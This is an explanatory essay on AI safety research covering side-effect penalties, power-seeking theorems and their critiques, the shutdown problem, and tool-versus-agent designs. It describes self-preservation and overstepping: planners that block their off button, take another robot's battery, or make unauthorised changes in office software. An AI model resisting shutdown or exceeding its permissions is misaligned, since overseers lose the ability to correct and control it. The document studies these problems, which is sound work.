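Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards by trial and error, have looked for a penalty that covers damage in general. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) contrast a vase in a robot's way with the eggs in an omelette. Breaking either is irreversible, but the robot can't make the omelette without breaking the eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from making one, however large the reward. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, based on how far the current state s has moved from a *baseline* state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the program had done nothing.

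They measure this distance by *relative reachability*:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and in the simplest version R(s; x) is 1 if the program can get from s to state x and 0 if it can't. The formula gives the share of all states that the program could reach from the baseline but no longer can. A simpler measure based only on whether the program can get back to the baseline would give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

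Suppose the coffee robot can also walk back from the office to the kitchen along the corridor. The robot can be in three places, the coffee can be in the kitchen, in the robot's grip or delivered, and the vase can be intact or broken. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states, all reachable at the start. After Plan B, the coffee is delivered and only 6 states are still reachable, 3 with the vase intact and 3 with it broken. After Plan A, only the 3 with a broken vase are reachable. If each step is compared with doing nothing, the penalties total 12/18 for Plan B and 15/18 for Plan A.

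A scaling factor β sets the weight of the penalty. If the robot again earns 10 for the coffee and loses 1 for each action, Plan A is worth 7 − (15/18)β and Plan B is worth 6 − (12/18)β. The robot crosses the hall if β is below 6 and takes the corridor if β is between 6 and 9. Above 9, both plans have negative value and the robot stays where it is, because delivering coffee is itself an irreversible change. The designers have to find a value between 6 and 9, and this range will be different for another task.

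The related *attainable utility* penalty looks at how well the program could pursue other aims. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replace the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here n is the number of invented reward functions, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the program could expect under the i-th of them after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. λ plays the same role as β. Unlike relative reachability, which penalises only losses, this formula also penalises an action that makes the program much better at pursuing other aims.

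The invented rewards don't have to describe anything people want. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated rewards lead to cautious and effective behaviour in small grid worlds. This is plausibly because a broken or blocked object is less useful for many purposes at once.

Turner and colleagues also tried the method with a single invented reward in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The program earned points for a task, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its score. On one task, it earned 111% as many points as an unpenalised program and caused 39% as many side effects. On another, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. Raising the largest value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the program more cautious, and higher values made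 it stop moving, as the coffee robot did when β was too large.

### Resisting changes made by others

A penalty for side effects can make a program interfere with other people if it compares the current state with a badly chosen baseline. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The program has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, in which nobody had eaten the sushi, programs using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change from that baseline, so the programs avoided a penalty by keeping it from the customer.

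This problem does not appear in classical planning, which assumes that only the planner changes anything. In an office, a robot with such a penalty might stop a colleague from throwing out a cracked vase or drinking the coffee.

Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the program had done nothing removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can create another. In a second test, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the program earns a reward for taking it off. With some penalties, the program took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so a broken vase counted as no change. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. They avoided it by comparing the program's action at each step with doing nothing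 from then on, so that the program is penalised only once for each change.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in that solution. A robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The robot is penalized when it opens the door. Once outside, it compares its options with doing nothing, which would leave the door open and the vase broken, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing with a world in which the robot had done nothing from the beginning, the baseline that had led to offsetting in the earlier tests.

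The same paper gives a precise test for interference, which is to remove the reward for the task and check whether the program could do better than the baseline behaviour, such as standing still. If it could, the penalty gives it a reason to interfere. The paper's own method rewards a program for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The program interfered with the sushi in every episode when the method had no baseline, but never when it had one. With the baseline, it also avoided the side effects in the other tests. However, the exact calculation ran out of memory on a small puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version handled the puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for a program without the method.

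Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with that outcome, spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the main unsolved problems to basic design decisions like this one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares each action with doing nothing for one step, but penalises only changes for the worse.

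### Permissions for software agents

By 2026, language models were using email, calendars and other office software, and the softbot's problem had become practical. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted every other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, as a violation. This is the opposite of a dont-disturb constraint, which permits everything it doesn't mention. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email, adding a comment to a related support ticket counts as a violation.

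The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs counted as successful. The second figure includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two fitted the description. The models should have asked for clarification, so any change was a violation, but these runs automatically counted as successful. On the other 156 tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs. The test measured whether the models exceeded their instructions, not how much harm they did.

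Telling models to ask for confirmation reduced violations by 52 to 71% in three models, but it also lowered their task success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. As with β, more caution meant less work got done. With a list of permissions, nobody has to foresee every kind of damage. But the researchers wrote a list for each task, which people don't do when they send an assistant a quick request.

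In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) instead label each tool in a simulated office by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a change that somebody can correct later, or does something irreversible. The model must get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action. This adds a fifth response to the four in Weld and Etzioni's planner, which could not ask the user.

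Training on these tasks raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on the kinds of task it had practised. The habit of asking first carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, because a model trained without the labels tended to associate asking with particular tool names. Labels are already common in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools, but Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools in which the labels were too coarse to show what an action does.

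### Why the model has to represent the harm

All of these methods depend on the program's domain model. If the coffee robot's model wrongly predicts that the vase will survive, the violation test finds no conflict and the planner approves Plan A. If the model leaves out the vase, it has 9 states instead of 18, and both routes make the same 6 unreachable. The penalties are then equal, so the robot takes the shorter route through the hall. Klassen and colleagues list the need for a sufficiently detailed model as one limitation of their work.

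To write a constraint against breaking the vase, or a penalty for breaking it, somebody has to decide in advance that the vase matters. Methods that count changed facts or reachable states don't require that decision, so they can protect a vase that is in the model even if nobody thought to protect it. But they are also more likely to treat a harmless change as damage.

The harm can also lie outside anything the software records. When an assistant sends a confidential email, the mailbox gains one message whether the recipient is the right person or the wrong one, so a planner that counted changes in the mailbox would rate the two actions as equal. Kovalenko and Redchych classify sending email as irreversible because the recipients will have read the message, a fact about people that somebody had to add to the tool's description.

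## Would a planner seek resources or resist being switched off?

A planner can select some harmful actions because they help its plan, whereas breaking the vase doesn't help the coffee robot deliver the coffee. The example that worries researchers most is a machine that stops people from switching it off. A planner can produce this behaviour from an ordinary list of preconditions, without any desire to live.

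### A colleague and a button

Suppose a button on the kitchen wall cuts the robot's power, and a colleague is about to press it. Classical planning assumes that only the planner changes anything, but some later planners accept events that happen at a set time. The coffee model now needs three more fluents, all true at the start: "robot powered", "button working" and "gripper empty". All five original actions require power, and "pick up" also requires an empty gripper, which it then fills. The model also gains one action and one event:

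| Addition | Preconditions | Deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Block button (action) | robot powered, robot in kitchen, gripper empty, button working | button working |
| Colleague presses button (event, after the second action) | button working | robot powered |

Plan A no longer works because the colleague presses the button after the robot has picked up the coffee and crossed the hall, leaving it without power for "hand over". Plan B fails at the same moment, while the robot is in the corridor. Only two plans still reach the goal, and both begin with "block button". The more efficient one continues with "pick up", "cross hall" and "hand over".

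A partial-order planner finds this plan in its usual way. "Hand over" needs "robot powered", so the planner records a causal link from "start" to "hand over". The colleague's press threatens this link because it would make "robot powered" false between those two steps. The planner can't move the press, because the model fixes its time, and it can't finish before the press, because the errand takes at least three actions. But the press cuts the power only if the button works, so the planner adds the subgoal of making "button working" false, which "block button" achieves. This is Weld and Etzioni's "confront" response, which their planner used to avoid doing damage.

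To the planner, "robot powered" is the same kind of fact as "robot has coffee". It protects the power supply only for as long as the plan needs it, and only if the model contains both a danger and a way to avert it:

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| The colleague presses the button after the third action | The planner returns Plan A and leaves the button alone |
| The model omits the colleague | The planner returns Plan A, and the real robot stops in the office, still holding the coffee |
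| The model omits "block button" | The planner finds no plan |

Leaving "block button" out of the model is weak protection, though. The planner could resist just as well with any other action that stops the colleague from using the button, such as locking the kitchen door while the colleague is outside.

The same applies to resources. If the robot's battery holds only enough charge for two actions, and the cleaning robot's battery is within reach, the planner will add a step to take that battery. It won't take a second one, because the errand doesn't need it and taking it would add another action.

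### When resistance pays

The colleague in this model is certain to press the button. More often a machine would face only a chance of this. Let p be the probability that somebody switches the robot off before it finishes, U the value of delivering the coffee, and c the cost of blocking the button. Leaving other costs aside, the robot can expect (1 − p)U if it ignores the button and U − c if it blocks it. Blocking pays when

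pU > c.

With U = 10 and c = 1, a 20% chance of shutdown gives the robot an expected loss of 2, which is more than c, so it blocks the button. At 5% the expected loss is only 0.5, so it doesn't. The threshold is 10%. If the goal were worth 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, so a planner with a more valuable goal resists smaller risks of shutdown. A planner that maximises only its chance of success ignores c and blocks the button whenever p is above zero.

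Programs that learn from rewards can pick up the same behaviour without anybody writing a model for them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. In a narrow corridor on its route, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. A short detour takes it over a button that disables the interruptions. Here pU is about 25 and the detour loses only a few points, so the robot scores much higher on average if it uses the button.

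A program trained with an algorithm called A2C learned to use the button, but one trained with an algorithm called Rainbow didn't. A2C learns how well its own behaviour turns out in practice, including when it gets stuck in the corridor. Rainbow learns the value of each move assuming it will make the best moves afterwards. When an interruption overrode Rainbow's move, the researchers had it learn from the move it actually made rather than the one it had proposed. Its training therefore never included a proposed move failing, and gave it no reason to avoid interruptions. The grid was tiny and the researchers had put the button there, but the result shows that resistance depends on how a program learns as well as on what it earns points for.

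### From one robot to almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to behave this way unless their designers explicitly counteract it. He calls these tendencies "drives". In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of a chess robot. He predicts that unless people design it very carefully, it will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

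The robot's goal of playing chess gives it a reason to prevent itself from being switched off, since it could then play no more games. It also has reason to acquire energy, matter and computing time, which would allow more or better games, and to improve its software, which would improve its play from then on. It has reason to protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, because changing that rule could make its future actions work against its present goal. This would happen if somebody changed a book-loving system into one that burns books. Designers might forbid the robot to modify itself, but Omohundro expects a capable system to treat any such barrier as a problem to solve, for example by building another program to do the forbidden work.

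The chess robot follows the same pattern as the blocked button, but its goal never ends. The coffee robot has no use for power after its errand, whereas the chess robot always has another game to play. Omohundro says the goal doesn't matter, but his example is persuasive in large part because of the goal he chose. A robot that had to play only one game would have far less reason to copy itself onto other machines.

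The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns because not filing would get in the way of many other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

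Bostrom combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, people could predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument. In a simple example of the basic idea, a robot can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and it stays forever in the one it reaches. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Every state is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward, so a robot that maximises reward will choose something other than shutdown in three cases out of four. With ten end states, it would do so in nine cases out of ten.

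The theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Turner and colleagues start with a reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each choice. For example, any four different rewards, such as 7, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 7 lands on shutdown in 6 of them and on another state in 18. This is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour staying on.

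The general version compares two sets of places where a policy could end up in the long run. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger, then at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so in most environments the comparison favours avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

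Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well a program could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the program could get starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the program has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, since the program can only get the reward of that one state. A state from which it can choose any of the other three end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

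Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and it needn't involve power over people. The same mathematics suggests that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it reduces what the robot could do later. The coffee robot still breaks its vase because its particular reward function is among those that favour the hall.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a program that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The most widely applicable result about shutdown also assumes that the program maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more generally. They acknowledge that designers usually try to write good reward functions, so some shuffles are more likely than others. The step from keeping options open to gathering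 resources at other people's expense is only a conjecture in their paper.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the policy be optimal. It covers decision procedures that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, including every procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. A STRIPS planner is easy to redirect in the everyday sense, since replacing the goal G produces a different plan. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* predicts that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, but the theorems don't establish this.

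### What the theorem can't predict

The philosopher David Thorstad doesn't think these results are enough to predict catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals to the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument that AI will disempower humanity requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

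Thorstad also objects that the theorem concerns the wrong behaviour, because an agent may avoid shutdown in order to help people, drink green tea or save whales. This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence that machines will try to take control. It matters less to the simpler argument about planners, in which the harm comes from an incomplete goal. A planner that blocks its off button makes that harm harder to stop, whatever the goal is.

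Another of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network has 100 states and there are still three other end states, the highest of 103 independent rewards will fall in Dreamland about 97% of the time. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would therefore choose to go there. If that is right, designers could easily keep most agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. But if agents wouldn't go there, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

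Finally, Thorstad doubts that shuffling reward functions is a good way to learn about real agents. Somebody who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values among the four outcomes would put a crime first. It doesn't follow that the person is lucky not to be a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning don't produce values at random, and neither does AI training.

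These objections greatly weaken the theorem as a prediction about any particular machine. They weaken the button example less, because it doesn't rely on counting goals. Somebody chose "coffee delivered" for an ordinary reason, and given the planner's model, that goal still leads it to block the button. A goal can therefore be unsafe even if it wasn't picked at random. To find out whether a given planner will resist being switched off, people have to look at its goal, its model and its actions.

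Thorstad expects more sophisticated systems to understand what people mean. The language model GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave moral reasons. Understanding what people mean isn't enough for a classical planner, as the broken vase showed. A language model might choose its actions differently, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of that. Researchers have since tested how such models behave when they face shutdown.

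### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Sia may care about the whole course of events, including what she does along the way. If she wants to calculate digits of π, for example, she might prefer not to stop to turn people into computers.

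Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts with different expected consequences. In the example of the four end states, likewise, shutdown ranks above any given one of the other states half the time. It usually fails to rank first only because it must outrank all three at once.

Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more options. She tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. She also tends to keep her desires as they are, since a future self with different desires would make choices that her present self likes less. Finally, she tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. Suppose that each day, for many days, she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Only one of her possible plans takes the first prize, so she will probably wait.

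This last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but it isn't a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can end the game alive or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so random desires will often favour it. The same bias might count against getting rid of humanity, because people force decisions on her and she could face fewer choices without them.

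Gallow adds that an act can remain unlikely even when a bias makes it more likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither. The tendency to keep one's desires is the most worrying of the three for shutdown, since people may want to switch a machine off in order to change its goal. Gallow accepts this, but doubts that this tendency would outweigh everything else in a real decision.

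The philosopher Christian Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney thinks they exposed a real gap, because the existing theorems assumed too much about agents' goals and surroundings. He therefore works with any finite decision tree and any utility function over its outcomes, and concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals.

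However, knowing that an agent seeks power often isn't enough to predict which option it will choose. If a robot can have either a van or a chemistry laboratory, we need to know something about its goal to judge which gives it more power. The prediction that agents will seek power is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. Instrumental convergence may therefore be of little use in predicting what an office robot will do, and rather more useful in the extreme case that worries Bostrom and Carlsmith. Tarsney remains unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe, partly because training these tendencies away may be easier than people fear.

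### Goals that end

How much a machine loses by being shut down depends on how much it still has to do. In the small model of the original coffee errand, most goals don't lead to resistance. The model has seven fluents, any of which could be a goal on its own. Three are true at the start, so the planner has nothing to do. Another three, "robot has coffee", "robot in office" and "robot in corridor", take one action each, and the robot finishes before the colleague presses the button. Only "coffee delivered" gives the planner a reason to block the shutdown.

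Gallow makes a similar point about an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or develop technology would delay the milk. The same is largely true of Carlsmith's coding agent, which has ten minutes to finish its task.

Discounting also shortens the horizon. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for as long as it runs. With a discount factor of γ, its future is worth 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 100 if γ = 0.99 and 2 if γ = 0.5. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of shutdown and that blocking the off button loses 1 point. With γ = 0.99, the robot blocks the button because leaving it alone would lose 5 points on average. With γ = 0.5, it would lose only 0.1 points on average, so it leaves the button alone.

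An agent with a limited goal may still seek resources. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. If it maximises the probability that it has succeeded, it can always count the paperclips again, and then acquire better equipment to check the count. Each check raises the probability by less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as checking carries no penalty and it has no better use for its time. A classical planner avoids this because its model treats success as certain once the goal holds. For a planner that allows for uncertainty, designers can penalise every action or accept a success rate below 100%. Jobs without a natural end, such as running a power grid or maximising a company's profits, are harder to limit in this way.

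### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that it is surprisingly difficult to design a useful planner that won't resist being switched off, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has since developed the problem further. The planner must shut down when people press its shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise do its job well. Any one of these requirements is easy to meet alone. For example, a machine that never does anything won't interfere with its button, but it won't do its job either.

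Adding "button working" to the coffee robot's goal only requires the button to work when the plan ends. If the robot can get back to the kitchen, it can cover the button, deliver the coffee, and return to uncover it before then. The constraint dont-disturb(button working) rules this out, but the planner can still lock the kitchen door so that the colleague can't reach the working button. Someone would have to foresee and forbid every such workaround.

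Another idea is to require the robot to be off at the end if the colleague presses the button. Logically, this rule is satisfied whenever the colleague doesn't press the button, so the robot can obey it by keeping the colleague out of the kitchen.

Designers could instead give the robot a reward S for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Suppose again that the coffee is worth 10, the chance of a press is 20%, and blocking the button costs 1. Suppose also that the robot can press the button itself, which costs 1 as well. Its choices are worth:

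- leaving the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × S = 8 + 0.2S
- blocking it: 10 − 1 = 9
- pressing it: S − 1

If S is below 5, the robot blocks the button. If S is above 11.25, it gives up on the coffee and presses the button to collect the reward. Between these values it leaves the button alone, as people want. But that range exists only because interfering reduces the robot's reward. If blocking and pressing each reduce it by just 0.01, S has to lie between 9.95 and about 10.01. The better a machine becomes at interfering, the more exactly designers have to match the reward for shutdown to the value of carrying on.

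That value also changes during the errand. If the robot spills the coffee, it has nothing left to earn, and pressing the button becomes its best option. A robot that can't reach the button might do something alarming to get a person to press it.

Soares and colleagues examined automatically adjusting the reward so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not somebody presses the button. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause a press, or to keep the button working. If the shortest route for a robot built this way ran over the button's cable and damaged it, the robot would take that route. An agent that builds or starts other programs would also have no reason to give them an off button.

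Thornley has proved that agents whose preferences meet some seemingly reasonable conditions will often try to influence whether their shutdown button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. One of Thornley's proposals is to train agents to compare only outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time, so that they have no preference between a shorter and a longer working life. Another approach is to leave the robot unsure what people want, so that it treats a person reaching for the button as evidence that it is about to do something wrong.

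## Is it safer if the planner only gives advice, or is unsure what people want?

The coffee robot breaks the vase and blocks the button because its planner treats the written goal as everything that matters, and because the robot can carry out the plan. One remedy, which McCarthy recommended for programs that people understand poorly, is to let the planner only give advice, so that people make every decision. Another is to let the planner act but leave it unsure what people want. It then has a reason to ask them, but it decides for itself when asking is worthwhile.

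### Showing the plan instead of carrying it out

The best-known argument for advice-only AI is Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). It explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, wouldn't recommend donating to an institute that hoped to find a safe objective for a superintelligent AI. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way, so he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the objective.

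His alternative was "tool AI", modelled on Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky described tools and agents as sharing their first step and differing in the second:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given the available data.
2. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely effects along the way and other actions that score well. An agent carries out the action.

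In most software, programmers can separate the two steps and leave out the instruction to act. A tool has no instruction to bring about a high value of P, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

In the coffee errand, a tool would display "pick up, cross hall, hand over" and the state it predicts at the end. A colleague could notice that "vase intact" has disappeared and ask for another plan. If the domain model omits the vase, constraints and penalties can't protect it, but the colleague might still object because people know things about the office that aren't in the model.

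Karnofsky also answered three objections. The first was that a self-improving AI would inevitably become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop, leaving a better tool. (Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, similarly expects improvement to come from many separate AI services rather than from one agent rewriting itself.) The second was that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe objectives, so the right response was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

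### Dangerous plans and inattentive readers

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the first step, searching for a plan, can itself be dangerous. A search powerful enough to find excellent plans may also find destructive ones that score well and that nobody had thought of. The search program might also plan its own work, find that more computing power would help, and try to get it before anyone has seen a result.

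Ordinary planning algorithms don't do this. A* changes only entries in its own memory, and the coffee model contains no actions that affect the computer. In *Superintelligence 16*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant observed that you can pause a constraint solver halfway and predict exactly what it will do next, even if you can't predict its answer. They expected trouble only from less transparent methods, such as neural networks. Another participant pointed out that training a network is a search that might find a program with goals of its own. Karnofsky's remedy is weaker for such a system, because nobody wrote its first step and there may be no clear place in the code to stop it.

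Harmful plans can also reach the user. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical superintelligent tool whose list of suggestions begins with dozens of ways to kill everyone and may contain no good plan. The post still considers such a list worthwhile, since people could correct the tool and ask again. A bad plan that looks good is harder to deal with. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people. For example, "Coffee delivered in three steps" accurately summarizes Plan A but omits the vase, even if the program isn't trying to deceive anyone.

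Long plans make this worse. Someone who spent ten seconds on each action in Blackbox's 105-action plan would need more than 17 minutes to read it, and would still have to work out how the actions affect one another. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool, and to lose the skills that checking requires, like drivers who follow their satnav without thinking. In computer-assisted chess tournaments, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting mistakes by the opposing team's human, including misplaced mouse clicks.

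Advice can also do harm that no single user could notice. Each driver who follows a navigation app may be taking a sensible route, but thousands of them can jam a road. A tool might also recommend that its owner give it more power. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most valuable resources, so the best plan for using the owner's resources may be to let the AI act.

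### Competition from systems that act

Gwern mainly argues that people won't stick to tools even if tools are safer. A person who approves each step slows the process. If human review takes half the time, making the software ten times faster shortens the total time from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the process runs only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast software could only double the speed. A trading firm that required human approval would therefore lose to one that didn't. Gwern thinks this explains why people can struggle to step in when a trading program goes wrong.

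Agents may also become more capable than tools, because they can choose what data to collect, which examples to learn from and how long to think about a problem. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so Gwern reasons that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act. Language models complicate this argument. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, told the Center for AI Policy podcast that chatbots became strong by imitating human text, and that the reinforcement learning added afterwards was not very good. By that account, most of their ability came from a fixed body of data.

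The economic prediction has held up better than Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would normally work as a tool. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to users wanting agents and companies being able to profit from them. Tools are no less safe as a result, but someone has to cover the cost of choosing them over agents, or require that choice.

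### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Karnofsky's tool still looks for the action that best achieves a given goal, whereas Bengio and colleagues propose a system that only explains and predicts. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain its data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists, help researchers build more capable AI safely, or check actions proposed by AI agents. To check an action, it would estimate the chance that the action causes a particular harm, and other software would block the action if the chance was too high.

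The proposal addresses the risk that training gives a system goals nobody intended. This problem hardly arises for Google Maps, because people wrote its scoring method. Language models first learn to imitate human text, then learn from rewards for answers people approve of. Bengio and colleagues suspect that both stages can create unintended goals. Imitation may reproduce human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards may favour answers that influence the reader.

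Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, many of them at Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, made the technical case a year later in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They propose rewriting most of the training text so that a claim X becomes "this author wrote X on this date". The predictor would then learn to explain why people write things, rather than to write like them. Training would also never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this second rule the central part of the safety case.

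The predictor also checks its own answers. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer, and p₀ the probability if it withholds the answer. The system withholds it when

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α.

If releasing an answer raises the risk from 1% to 2%, the left side is about 0.70, so a threshold of α = 0.5 blocks the answer and α = 1 lets it through. An increase from one in a million to two in a million gives almost the same result, 0.69. For small risks, the rule therefore depends on the ratio between the two risks and hardly at all on their size. People also have to specify the harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

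Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of harm above a set limit despite the check:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

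This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if a single misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be vastly different, at 1%. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, and experiments could refute the claim that R is small but couldn't establish it on their own. The paper also has no finished method for rewriting the training text, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work.

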